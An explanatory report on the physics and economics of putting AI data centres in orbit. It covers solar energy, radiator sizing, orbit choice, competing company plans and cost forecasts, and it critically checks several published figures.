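# Physical limits on AI computing in space

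## How a computer in space gets power and loses heat

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, used mainly for computing, which in current proposals is mostly AI. Solar panels supply the electricity, chips much like those in ordinary data centres use it, radiators shed the heat, and lasers or radio carry the results to the ground. So far only small prototypes have flown. According to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, the start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, into orbit on a 60 kg satellite as a prelude to an orbital data centre that would need five gigawatts by 2035.

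Computing in space is attractive because of sunlight. The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, is the study behind Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites carrying Google's own AI chips.

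### One joule, from sunlight to infrared

At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of a solar panel directly facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts of sunlight, or 1,361 joules per second.

The panel turns about a fifth of each joule of sunlight into electricity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, estimating the output of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, assume that cells with 22% efficiency cover 90% of the panel, which gives 0.20 joules, or 270 watts per square metre. Quartz (2026) reports a similar 250 watts per square metre for AI1, the computing satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, and 150 kilowatts in total, which implies about 600 square metres of panel. The rest of the sunlight either reflects off the panel or warms it, and the panel radiates that heat from its front and back, so the computer's cooling system doesn't have to remove it.

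The converters and wiring between the panel and the computer then lose some of the electricity. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering and cost model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses a range of 5 to 12% for this loss. Roughly 0.18 joules reach the chips.

Practically all the electrical energy that reaches the chips becomes heat. A chip computes by moving small electric charges on and off its transistors and wires. Pushing charge through a resistance produces heat, and when a wire discharges, the energy it held also becomes heat. The pattern of charges left at the end of a calculation stores almost none of the energy used to make it. Since energy is conserved and the chip has done no mechanical work, the rest must become heat. (Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer bound, but present chips release so much more that the bound makes no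 difference here.) A little energy does escape as laser light carrying data. Turyshev treats this as negligible, which is reasonable given that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume a 5-watt transmitter for a link between satellites, while AI1 averages 120,000 watts of computing.

The heat flows from the chip into a metal plate, then into a liquid or a sealed heat pipe, and then to a radiator, a surface that sends the heat into space as infrared light. If the radiator sheds less power than the chips take in, the satellite warms until the two balance or the chips shut down.

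The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P/A = εσT⁴

P/A is the power per unit area, in watts per square metre. T is the surface's temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfectly black one.

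A black surface at 300 K (27 °C) emits about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so a thin panel open to space on both sides emits about 920. At that temperature, an ideal two-sided panel would need an area of about 130 square metres to shed AI1's average 120 kilowatts, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface a tenth hotter, at 330 K, emits 46% more.

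All warm objects radiate like this, and their temperature sets the wavelength. The Sun's surface, at nearly 5,800 K, emits mostly visible and near-infrared light. A radiator at 300 K emits most strongly at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres, far into the infrared. University of Hawaii's *Thermal Control*, a textbook chapter on spacecraft, explains that people associate heat radiation with infrared only because things on Earth are fairly cool.

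### Why space is cold but insulates

In orbit, a computer can reject waste heat only by radiation, according to NASA's *Spacecraft Thermal Engineering Course* (2022). Every data centre on the ground ultimately releases its heat into air or water. Space is cold, but it doesn't cool a computer as cold air would, because a vacuum has hardly any molecules to carry heat away. eoPortal's *ISS* compares the effect to a vacuum flask keeping coffee hot. The International Space Station pumps liquid through tubes to collect heat and carry it to radiators outside.

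The cold of space does help in one respect, because a radiator facing it gets almost no heat back. A wall in a room at 300 K also emits roughly 460 watts per square metre, but the rest of the room sends back the same amount. The background of deep space, at 2.7 K, sends back about three millionths of a watt per square metre.

SpaceX's *STARMIND*, the company's page on its AI satellites, advertises "superior cooling" and a tenfold cut in the power that cooling consumes. This is reasonable as a claim about electricity, since a radiator needs pumps but no chillers, fans or cooling towers. But the radiator also needs a large surface, which a rocket has to lift.

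### The dawn-dusk orbit

Low Earth orbit covers heights up to about 2,000 km. A satellite there moves at about 7.8 km per second and circles Earth in about 90 minutes, according to the European Space Agency's guide *Types of orbits* (2020). Most proposals for AI computing in space use orbits 500 to 1,000 km high, which are cheaper to reach than higher orbits and keep the signal delay short.

The drawback is Earth's shadow. Turyshev puts the sunlit share of an orbit anywhere between 0.6 and 0.98, depending on its geometry, and darkness is expensive in two ways. Batteries have to carry the computers through it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates 4.9 to 9.7 tonnes of battery for each megawatt, with no spares, and a satellite that passes through shadow on every lap drains and recharges those batteries about 16 times a day. The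 panels must also be bigger, because during the sunlit part of the lap they run the computers and refill the batteries at once. In Turyshev's energy balance the panels must supply the load multiplied by

1 + (1 − f)/(fη)

where f is the sunlit share and η is the fraction of stored energy that the battery gives back. With η at 0.9, an orbit that is 60% sunlit needs panels 74% larger than the load alone would require. At 98% sunlit the extra is 2%.

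The dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. The satellite flies nearly over the poles, above the line where day meets night, so the Sun stays off to one side and Earth seldom blocks the sunlight. As Earth travels round the Sun, the plane of the orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to keep this arrangement. This takes no engine, because Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and at the right combination of height and tilt the pull of the bulge turns the plane once a year. Orbits that turn at this rate are called Sun-synchronous, and ESA gives 600 to 800 km as their usual height.

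*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) assumes unbroken sunlight for a satellite at 1,000 km, which is a little generous. Because Earth's axis is tilted, the plane of the orbit cannot stay perpendicular to the sunlight in every season. At 600 km, near one of the solstices, the Sun is about 59° from the orbital plane, and Turyshev's shadow formula gives up to 20 minutes of darkness per orbit. Averaged over the year, the satellite is in darkness for a few per cent of the time. This is consistent with the 95% availability in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI.

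### How much more sunlight

Forethought finds that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces 3 to 5 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that it receives up to 8 times as much solar energy in a year as a panel at mid-latitude. Their figures for the panel in orbit are nearly the same, so the two estimates differ mainly in their figures for the panel on the ground.

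Panels at Forethought's good site average 28 to 32% of their rated output over the year, after accounting for night, weather and the Sun's changing angle. Manufacturers rate ground panels under 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre, so this average is equivalent to constant sunlight of 280 to 320 watts per square metre. The figure in orbit is 95% of 1,361, or about 1,290 watts per square metre, which is 4.0 to 4.6 times as much. A factor of 8 would imply a ground average of only 170 watts per square metre, which is plausible for a fixed panel under ordinary mid-latitude cloud. A company that can choose where to build will choose somewhere sunny, so 4.0 to 4.6 is the fairer guide.

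Cheap silicon cells wear out faster in orbit. Forethought assumes they lose 8% of their output a year, which leaves 66% after five years. However, comparing only yearly energy leaves out the value of the steady supply in orbit. To run a computer day and night on ground solar alone, Forethought budgets 80 kilowatt-hours of battery for every kilowatt, and the batteries make up 69% of the power system's cost.

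### From a chip to a gigawatt

The server version of the H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, less than many kettles. Data centres pack such chips into racks, cabinets the size of a large refrigerator, and the power each rack needs has risen fast. By 2027 a single advanced rack could have a peak demand equal to that of 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, compared the AI1 satellite to Nvidia's GB300 rack, for which TechSpot (2026) gives a figure of 140 kilowatts. One AI1 satellite, with an average of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150, therefore uses about as much power as one rack.

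The largest AI data centres now under discussion would draw a gigawatt (a billion watts) or more. All the world's data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and the IEA projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

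| Load | Average power | Equivalent in AI1 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip at full power | 0.7 kW | 1/170 |
| One AI1 satellite, about one rack | 120 kW | 1 |
| A very large AI data centre | 1 GW | 8,300 |
| All data centres in 2025 | 55 GW | 460,000 |
| All data centres in 2030, projected | 108 GW | 900,000 |

The satellite counts are rough. They include no spares, and the world totals include electricity for cooling on the ground, much of which a satellite would not need.

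Because a rocket has to lift every part of the system, engineers compare designs by mass per kilowatt, meaning the kilograms of satellite launched for each kilowatt delivered to the computing hardware. SpaceX's figure for AI1, 70 kilowatts per ton, is about 14 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev's model of a one-megawatt satellite gives 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, and much of the argument about cost depends on this difference.

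Total ionising dose is the amount of radiation a chip has absorbed over its life, measured in rad. This radiation slowly degrades the chip. A single-event effect is a fault caused by a single energetic particle, anything from a flipped bit to a crash.

### Possible, cheaper, and how fast

Debates about orbital computing often confuse three questions, which are whether it is physically possible, whether it is cheaper than building on Earth, and how fast it could grow. Answering one does little to answer the others.

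AI computing in space already works on a small scale. Forethought reports that a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run Qwen3, an Alibaba language model, in orbit. It is still unclear whether this can work at gigawatt scale for years without repair.

A physically feasible satellite can easily be too expensive. Turyshev multiplies the combined price of building and launching a kilogram by the mass per kilowatt, then adds the cost of data links and operations. The total must not exceed what a kilowatt of data-centre infrastructure costs on the ground. At 40 kg per kilowatt, every extra $100 per kilogram adds $4,000 per kilowatt.

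How quickly computing can be deployed in orbit depends on factories, launch sites and permits. Turyshev calculates that the average load of US data centres will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year up to 2028. Matching that growth with 100-kilowatt satellites would take 34,000 to 92,000 of them a year, compared with the roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites SpaceX launched in 2025. But Forethought reports that the wait for a grid connection stretches to five years in many US regions, and a company that cannot get power on the ground may be willing to pay more for it in space.

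## Who expects AI computing to move to orbit and who does not

SpaceX expects orbit to become the cheapest place to run AI within a few years, and the start-up Starcloud has built its business on the same idea. Researchers at Google and Forethought think this could happen in the 2030s if rockets become much cheaper. Turyshev and Kees van Berkel, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, also think physics allows orbital data centres to work, but that they would be a worse choice than data centres on the ground for the largest jobs.

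### SpaceX and a million tonnes a year

Musk calculates that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually if each tonne delivered 100 kilowatts. He also predicts that within two to three years "the lowest-cost way to generate AI compute will be in space" (van Berkel, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, 2026). He says the satellites will need no maintenance, and he sees a path to launching a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year from Earth.

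The multiplication is right, but both inputs go far beyond what SpaceX has achieved. AI1, the company's first computing satellite, would deliver 70 kilowatts per tonne on SpaceX's figures, which lowers the yearly total to 70 gigawatts. Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing, would need about 6,700 flights a year, or 18 a day, to lift a million tonnes. This assumes 150 tonnes per flight, the low end of the capacity that Forethought gives for the rocket. The original total nearly equals the 108 gigawatts that the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030.

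SpaceX is better placed than anyone else to try moving AI computing to orbit. It has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, builds them in large numbers, launches them on its own rockets and owns an AI developer, xAI. SpaceX describes its AI satellites as simpler than the Starlinks it already makes, and Starlink's laser network would carry their results towards the ground. The company is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that it expects to produce thousands of AI satellites, starting in late 2027 at the earliest. It lists launch capacity and the supply of AI chips among the constraints it has yet to overcome, and plans to make chips in a joint project with Tesla.

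On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio communications in the United States, to approve up to a million satellites. In the application, quoted in a public notice from the FCC (2026), SpaceX called the system a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". On the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, this is a civilisation that uses the full power of its star. In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) made a more practical case, arguing that demand for AI computing is surging and that orbit offers abundant solar energy and radiative cooling. SpaceX also argues that satellites are the fastest way to add computing, because electricity is getting harder to find on Earth.

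A million satellites averaging 120 kilowatts would supply 120 gigawatts. According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), that would power tens of millions of GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), potentially as many as 100 million. At Musk's rate of 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would launch them all in about 14 months.

### The AI1 satellite

Musk showed the design of AI1 in a 30-minute video in June 2026, as SpaceX prepared to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). Most of the figures below come from SpaceX. The radiator area, number of satellites per launch and prototype date are less certain because they come from Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a news post by a seller of Tesla accessories.

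| Property of AI1 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Power to the computers, average | 120 kW |
| Power to the computers, peak | 150 kW |
| Power per tonne of satellite | 70 kW |
| Wingspan, deployed | 70 m |
| Height, deployed | 20 m |
| Radiator | 110 m², with pumped liquid |
| Orbit | about 600 km |
| Satellites per Starship launch | 30 to 50 |
| First prototypes | early 2027 |

SpaceX's specification for AI1 lists an average of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150 for what it calls the compute payload, the power used by the computers. News reports sometimes give one figure and sometimes the other. Quartz also gives 150 kilowatts as the output of the solar panels. At peak, the computers would therefore use all the power from the panels and leave none for pumps and lasers, so AI1 could presumably sustain its peak only while drawing on a battery.

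The two figures differ because AI chips seldom run at full power. According to Basenor, Musk wrote in a post on 16 July 2026 that GPUs average about two-thirds of their peak power over a day of continuous inference (running a trained model to answer requests). In the same post, he raised AI1's power to about 160 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, with help from batteries. That would be enough for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. SpaceX's own page still listed 120 and 150 kilowatts in August.

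AI1's mass is less clear. If the figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne refers to peak power, the satellite has a mass of about 2.1 tonnes, or 18 kg per kilowatt of average power. If it refers to average power, the mass is 1.7 tonnes, or 14 kg per kilowatt.

### Starcloud

Starcloud proposed orbital data centres before SpaceX did. Van Berkel traces the idea to a white paper in which Starcloud promised cheap solar energy, lower cooling costs through passive radiators, and almost unlimited room to grow. Starcloud-1, the satellite that carried the company's H100 chip, flew in November 2025, according to *Technical Report on AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

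Starcloud has since asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing, according to the newsletter article *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026). That is about 227 kilowatts per satellite, more than 300 times the full power of the one chip on Starcloud-1. In August 2026 the company raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion from investors including Nvidia.

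Starcloud's weak point is launch, because it is designing its next large satellite, Starcloud-3, to fly on Starship, which belongs to its biggest competitor, SpaceX. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects launches to be hard to book once SpaceX retires its current main rocket, the Falcon 9, in 2028. SpaceX can decide how many of Starship's early flights to sell and how many to keep for AI1, so Starcloud could be unable to build much orbital computing even if it is right about the idea.

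### Google's cluster

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. The plan uses many smaller satellites instead of a few very large spacecraft, and flies them so close together that they can work as one computer. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) describes an example with 81 satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit 650 km up. The cluster is 2 km across, and the distance between neighbouring satellites varies between about 100 and 200 metres as they circle Earth.

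The satellites have to be this close because lasers connect them. To match a data centre on the ground, each link must carry tens of terabits per second, which requires thousands of times more light than ordinary long-range links between satellites receive. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a satellite 200 metres away gets 25 times as much light as one a kilometre away from the same transmitter. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Beals's team also simulated the cluster's orbits and found that the satellites would probably need only modest thruster firings to stay in formation.

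Google's economic claim is more cautious than Musk's. Beals writes that launch prices may fall below $200 per kg by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching and operating a data centre in space would cost roughly as much per kilowatt each year as a ground data centre spends on energy. Beals concludes that neither fundamental physics nor insurmountable economic barriers rule the idea out. Many problems remain unsolved, including heat, fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit.

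Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with Planet Labs, which operates Earth-imaging satellites. Google has since flown one satellite ahead of schedule and plans to launch a pair in 2027.

### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's forecast depends mainly on SpaceX's Starship rocket. Its researchers estimate that orbital data centres would cost about the same as ground ones once launch costs fall to around $100 per kg, which in their model requires each Starship to fly about ten times. If Starship's development stays roughly on track, they expect that to happen three to five years after their May 2026 assessment. They think orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but could take much or even most of the AI computing that companies build during the 2030s. They also see advantages that do not appear in a cost model, such as avoiding local permits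 and making it harder for thieves to copy data.

In their slow scenario, even a large launch programme adds relatively little computing. Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and in 2031, 18 Starships each fly every six days. Those 1,095 launches put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit, while builders on the ground may have added 100 gigawatts by 2030. In the fast scenario, Starship is rapidly reusable by 2027, and SpaceX has built at least 48 Starships by early 2028.

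The fast scenario leaves little time for setbacks. In May, Forethought wrote that SpaceX had flown a booster twice but had not yet caught or reused the upper stage, which is harder because that stage must survive re-entry from orbit. On Starship's fifteenth test flight, in November 2026, SpaceX called off an attempt to catch the booster, according to Space.com's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026). One abandoned catch proves little, since SpaceX had caught boosters before.

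Forethought's dates also assume no transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change how fast the whole economy develops. If such AI arrives first, the forecast no longer applies.

### The case that the ground will usually win

Turyshev separates three kinds of work by where the data comes from and where the results go. The first is computing for spacecraft. A satellite that photographs Earth, for example, could analyse its own images and send down only the useful ones. The second is computing that could share a communications satellite's existing antennas, power and ground stations. Turyshev considers both uses credible in the near term. The third is general computing for people on the ground, which SpaceX and Google have in mind, and it compares much less favourably with ordinary data centres.

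In Turyshev's model, that third kind is competitive only if the work exchanges little data with the ground for the energy it uses, the chips are busy most of the time, the satellites last for years, and building and launching them is very cheap. For a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev finds that today's Falcon 9 launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times the entire budget for building and launching it. The budget reflects conditions in the United States, so the result would change in a country where power is cheaper or scarcer.

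Van Berkel is sceptical for a different reason. He accepts Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne and assumes a launch price of $200 per kg. Launching a gigawatt would then cost $2 billion, which is small compared with the $35 to $60 billion he gives for building a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground. He also finds passive cooling plausible for a 100-kilowatt satellite and agrees that running costs would be lower in orbit.

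Van Berkel objects to the network between satellites. He treats each satellite as one rack and imagines 8,000 of them, each connected by laser to four or six neighbours. A data centre on the ground connects its racks through layers of switches, so that half of them can send data to the other half at full speed. Companies train their largest models on hundreds of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves chips idle. He concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete.

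Van Berkel takes Musk's mass figure without checking it against a satellite design, so his use of it isn't evidence for it. At Turyshev's 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, the same $200 per kg would put the launch cost at $6.8 to $11.8 billion per gigawatt, which is much more than $2 billion but still less than half the cost of the ground data centre. The cost of building each kilogram of satellite therefore matters a great deal, and van Berkel's launch estimate leaves it out.

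### What has flown by December 2026

| Project | What has flown | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One H100 chip, launched November 2025 | A prototype in lunar orbit, 2028 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation, China | 12 satellites, on which operators ran the Qwen3 language model | |
| Google's Suncatcher | Four AI chips, launched 1 October 2026 | Two satellites in 2027 |
| SpaceX's AI1 | Nothing yet | Prototypes in early 2027 |

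These flights provide little evidence about running many chips without pause. Google's refrigerator-sized satellite, MVP, carries four TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Maxwell (2026) writes in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down. The satellite evidently cannot shed heat as fast as the chips produce it. Google fitted the chips into a ready-made Planet Labs satellite to fly sooner, so the 15-minute limit reflects that satellite more than the limits of a purpose-built one. But no flight has yet tested the continuous cooling that AI1 needs at 120 kilowatts.

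A spacecraft built by Firefly will carry Starcloud's lunar prototype, according to Boyle (2026) in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*. Forethought also lists Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, among the firms entering the field. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket lifts 45 tonnes, less than a third of Starship's capacity, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage.

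The chip maker Nvidia is also preparing for AI computing in orbit. On 1 December 2026 it presented a version of its Vera Rubin AI computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026).

### What regulators have approved

The FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites on 25 November 2026. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The approval may be incomplete for the higher orbits, because SpaceX's plans for limiting debris above 600 km still await a decision, according to a blog post by Ravi Gill (2026), *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites*.

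SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of its million satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The early deadlines are easy, but if SpaceX launched only the required minimum until 2038, it would then have to launch 250,000 satellites a year for two years. At 120 kilowatts each, that is 30 gigawatts a year, less than a third of Musk's target.

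The approval allows SpaceX to launch the satellites but does not show that it is able to. The FCC's main task is to stop satellite operators from interfering with one another's radio signals, and it sets deadlines so that companies don't hold frequencies they never use. Smith reports that five of the nine companies on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, are American and need FCC approval. So far only SpaceX has it.

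Some opponents object to the satellites whether or not they make economic sense. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, because so many satellites would interfere with telescopes and change the night sky. The Secure World Foundation asked for a review of the effects of more launches and of burning up so many old satellites in the atmosphere. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment lie outside its authority.

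### What the disagreement turns on

One dispute is about how heavy and how large radiators need to be. Forethought thinks new carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kg, which means 3 to 6 kg of cooling equipment per kilowatt, but acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators this light at the size a data centre would need. With radiators that performed like those on the International Space Station, the cooling equipment would weigh about 77 kg per kilowatt. Turyshev's one-megawatt design needs 2.5 square metres of radiator per kilowatt, whereas AI1's reported radiator has only 0.9. A hotter radiator can be much smaller, so different temperature assumptions may explain some of this gap.

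The mass of the whole satellite is a larger source of disagreement.

| Source of the figure | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Musk's arithmetic | 10 kg |
| AI1, from SpaceX's specification | 14 to 18 kg |
| Turyshev's one-megawatt model | 34 to 59 kg |
| Forethought's slow scenario, at 150 tonnes per launch | 41 kg |

There are reasons to doubt the figures for AI1. Van Berkel lists the latest Starlink design, the V3, at 2,000 kg with 250 square metres of solar panel. AI1 would weigh about the same but carry roughly 600 square metres of panel, a rack of computers and a large radiator. Basenor's report that each Starship would carry 30 to 50 of them also suggests a heavier satellite. Fifty satellites of about 2.1 tonnes would weigh only 107 tonnes, well below Starship's capacity, although they may fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit. The prototypes due in 2027 should settle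 the question if SpaceX publishes their mass and average power.

The required launch price depends on the mass launched per kilowatt. At $200 per kg, launching one kilowatt costs $2,000 with Musk's figure and $11,800 with Turyshev's highest. Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kg, so the price would have to fall a lot even with Musk's figure.

Failures are harder to estimate, because so few AI chips have spent long in orbit. Musk assumes no maintenance, which is true in that no one will visit the satellites. But that also means no one will replace failed chips, as technicians regularly do in ground data centres. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing each year, which leaves 62% after five years, and says the true rate could be higher or lower.

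Which AI jobs can move to orbit depends on data links. SpaceX plans to send results down through Starlink, which suits inference because a request and its answer are small. But Guo and colleagues warn that putting chips and power in orbit doesn't guarantee a usable service. A satellite 550 km up stays in view of a ground station for only about 4.5 minutes as it passes overhead, so requests often have to travel through other satellites, and the available routes keep changing. Training needs far faster links between computers. Google hopes to get them by flying its satellites close together, but van Berkel doubts that this will be enough for the largest models.

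Forecasts differ most on how far launches can scale. Musk's figure of 100 gigawatts a year is 25 times the amount launched in 2031 in Forethought's slow scenario. Forethought adds that by the time Starship can fly often enough, AI chips may be in short supply instead of rockets. Orbital and ground data centres would then compete for the same chips, and moving to space would not increase the total amount of computing.

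## Cooling by radiation

Pan (2026) argues in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that heat may be the biggest obstacle to orbital data centres. SpaceX, by contrast, writes of "readily available power and cooling in space". Popular debate exaggerates both views, with some people claiming that nobody can cool a data centre in a vacuum and others that cooling one in space is effortless. Conservation of energy refutes the first claim. The second ignores the size and mass of the radiator, which the engineering studies disagree about.

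### The most heat a solar-powered satellite can have

A solar-powered satellite never has to shed more heat than it absorbs from sunlight, plus a small amount from Earth. The efficiency of its solar cells changes only how that heat is divided between the chips and the solar panel.

Take a flat black panel that faces the Sun and has chips spread evenly across its back. Each square metre absorbs 1,361 watts and radiates from two faces, so by the Stefan–Boltzmann law its temperature settles where

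2σT⁴ = 1,361

This gives 331 K, or 58 °C. In low Earth orbit, infrared from Earth raises the temperature to about 65 °C. AI chips on the ground routinely run hotter than that. Longest Path Search's blog post *Cooling in space* (2026) also concludes that cooling isn't a fundamental limit.

Real surfaces radiate somewhat less heat than black ones at the same temperature. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose hanging thousands of small computers and solar panels along a cable several kilometres long. Their thin solar film emits only about 60% as much infrared as a black surface would, and they calculate that its temperature would settle near 360 K (87 °C). The film can survive that temperature, and the chips have their own radiator.

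The flat-panel argument assumes that the heat is already spread out, but in a real computer it is concentrated in the chips. An AI chip can easily release 60 watts from each square centimetre. To radiate that much directly, the chip's surface would have to be at about 1,800 K, roughly the melting point of iron. Engineers therefore have to carry heat from a few square centimetres of silicon to many square metres of radiator without too large a drop in temperature on the way.

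Putting the same chips in a smaller box doesn't reduce the size of the radiator they need. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), Nvidia wants its new space computer to have a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent rack on the ground. But its 72 Rubin chips, rated at 1,800 watts each, would still produce 130 kilowatts of heat at full power.

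### What a radiator sheds, and what it absorbs

AI1 and most other designs keep the chips together and pump their heat to a separate radiator. The radiator emits infrared but also absorbs some radiation, and only the difference is available for cooling the chips. Forethought calculates the difference for a thin panel that radiates from both faces:

P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(aS + σT_E⁴)

P is the net heat shed by each square metre of panel. The first term is the panel's own emission, the second is direct sunlight on one face, and the last is reflected sunlight and infrared from Earth. Forethought assumes a white spacecraft paint with emissivity ε = 0.92 that absorbs a fraction α = 0.09 of the sunlight striking it. The intensity of sunlight, S, is 1,366 watts per square metre. Earth reflects a fraction a = 0.3 of that and emits like a black body at T_E = 253 K. The view factor F measures how much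 of Earth's radiation reaches the panel, and Forethought sets it at 0.25.

At 20 °C the two faces emit 770 watts per square metre. The panel absorbs 123 watts of direct sunlight and 14 watts from Earth, which leaves 633 watts for cooling the computer. The panel needs its white paint because a black panel at 20 °C in full sunlight would absorb far more than it emitted and would heat the computer.

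Forethought's last term mistakenly multiplies Earth's infrared by 0.09, the fraction of *sunlight* that the paint absorbs. A surface absorbs each wavelength as well as it emits it, and Earth's infrared has nearly the same wavelengths as the radiator's own. White paint therefore absorbs about 92% of the infrared arriving from Earth, even though it reflects visible light. Turyshev correctly uses the infrared emissivity here. The correction raises the absorbed infrared from 5 to 53 watts per square metre and lowers the net figure at 20 °C from 633 to 585, about 8%.

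The table gives the panel area that would shed 120 kilowatts, AI1's average computing power, before and after this correction.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat shed, Forethought | Area for 120 kW | Net heat shed, corrected | Area for 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 633 W/m² | 190 m² | 585 W/m² | 205 m² |
| 40 °C | 866 W/m² | 139 m² | 818 W/m² | 147 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,485 W/m² | 81 m² | 1,437 W/m² | 84 m² |

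The panel's direction matters more than the correction. A panel facing the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit stands upright relative to the ground, and at 600 km each of its faces has a view factor to Earth of about 0.25. Forethought counts Earth only once. Counting it on both sides lowers the figure at 20 °C to about 520 watts. However, a radiator does not have to face the Sun. Holding it edge-on to the Sun and upright to Earth removes the direct sunlight and raises the figure to about 645 watts. Forethought's original 633 is therefore close to right for a well-pointed radiator, because its errors roughly cancel.

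Turyshev treats pointing as a requirement for megawatt satellites. A radiator has to be 25% larger if it absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits, and 67% larger if it absorbs 40% as much.

### Panels, faces and the size of AI1's radiator

At average power, each square metre of AI1's 110-square-metre radiator has to shed about 1,090 watts. Forethought's equation, with Earth's infrared corrected, gives a radiator temperature of about 55 °C if the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun and nearly 65 °C if it faces the Sun. These temperatures assume that the 110 square metres counts each panel once. If it counted both faces, the panels would cover only 55 square metres and would have to run at more than 110 °C. The chips can't run that hot, so SpaceX almost certainly counted each panel once.

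AI1's solar array supplies 150 kilowatts, so its electrical equipment can't produce more heat than that for long. At that load, the radiator would reach about 72 to 80 °C. At the 160-kilowatt average Musk gave later, it would get slightly hotter unless SpaceX enlarged it.

Turyshev's areas look much larger, mainly because the equations contain no factor of two for a panel's two faces and so give the area of emitting surface rather than the area of the panel. At 350 K (77 °C), with an emissivity of 0.90 and 15% of the view to space blocked, each square metre of surface emits 651 watts. Shedding a megawatt of heat would then take about 1,500 square metres in ideal conditions. A satellite that delivers a megawatt to its computers must also shed heat from converters, pumps and other equipment. Turyshev adds 25% for them, which brings the ideal area to 1,920 square metres. Allowing for 150 watts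 of absorbed heat per square metre brings it to 2,500, Turyshev's base case.

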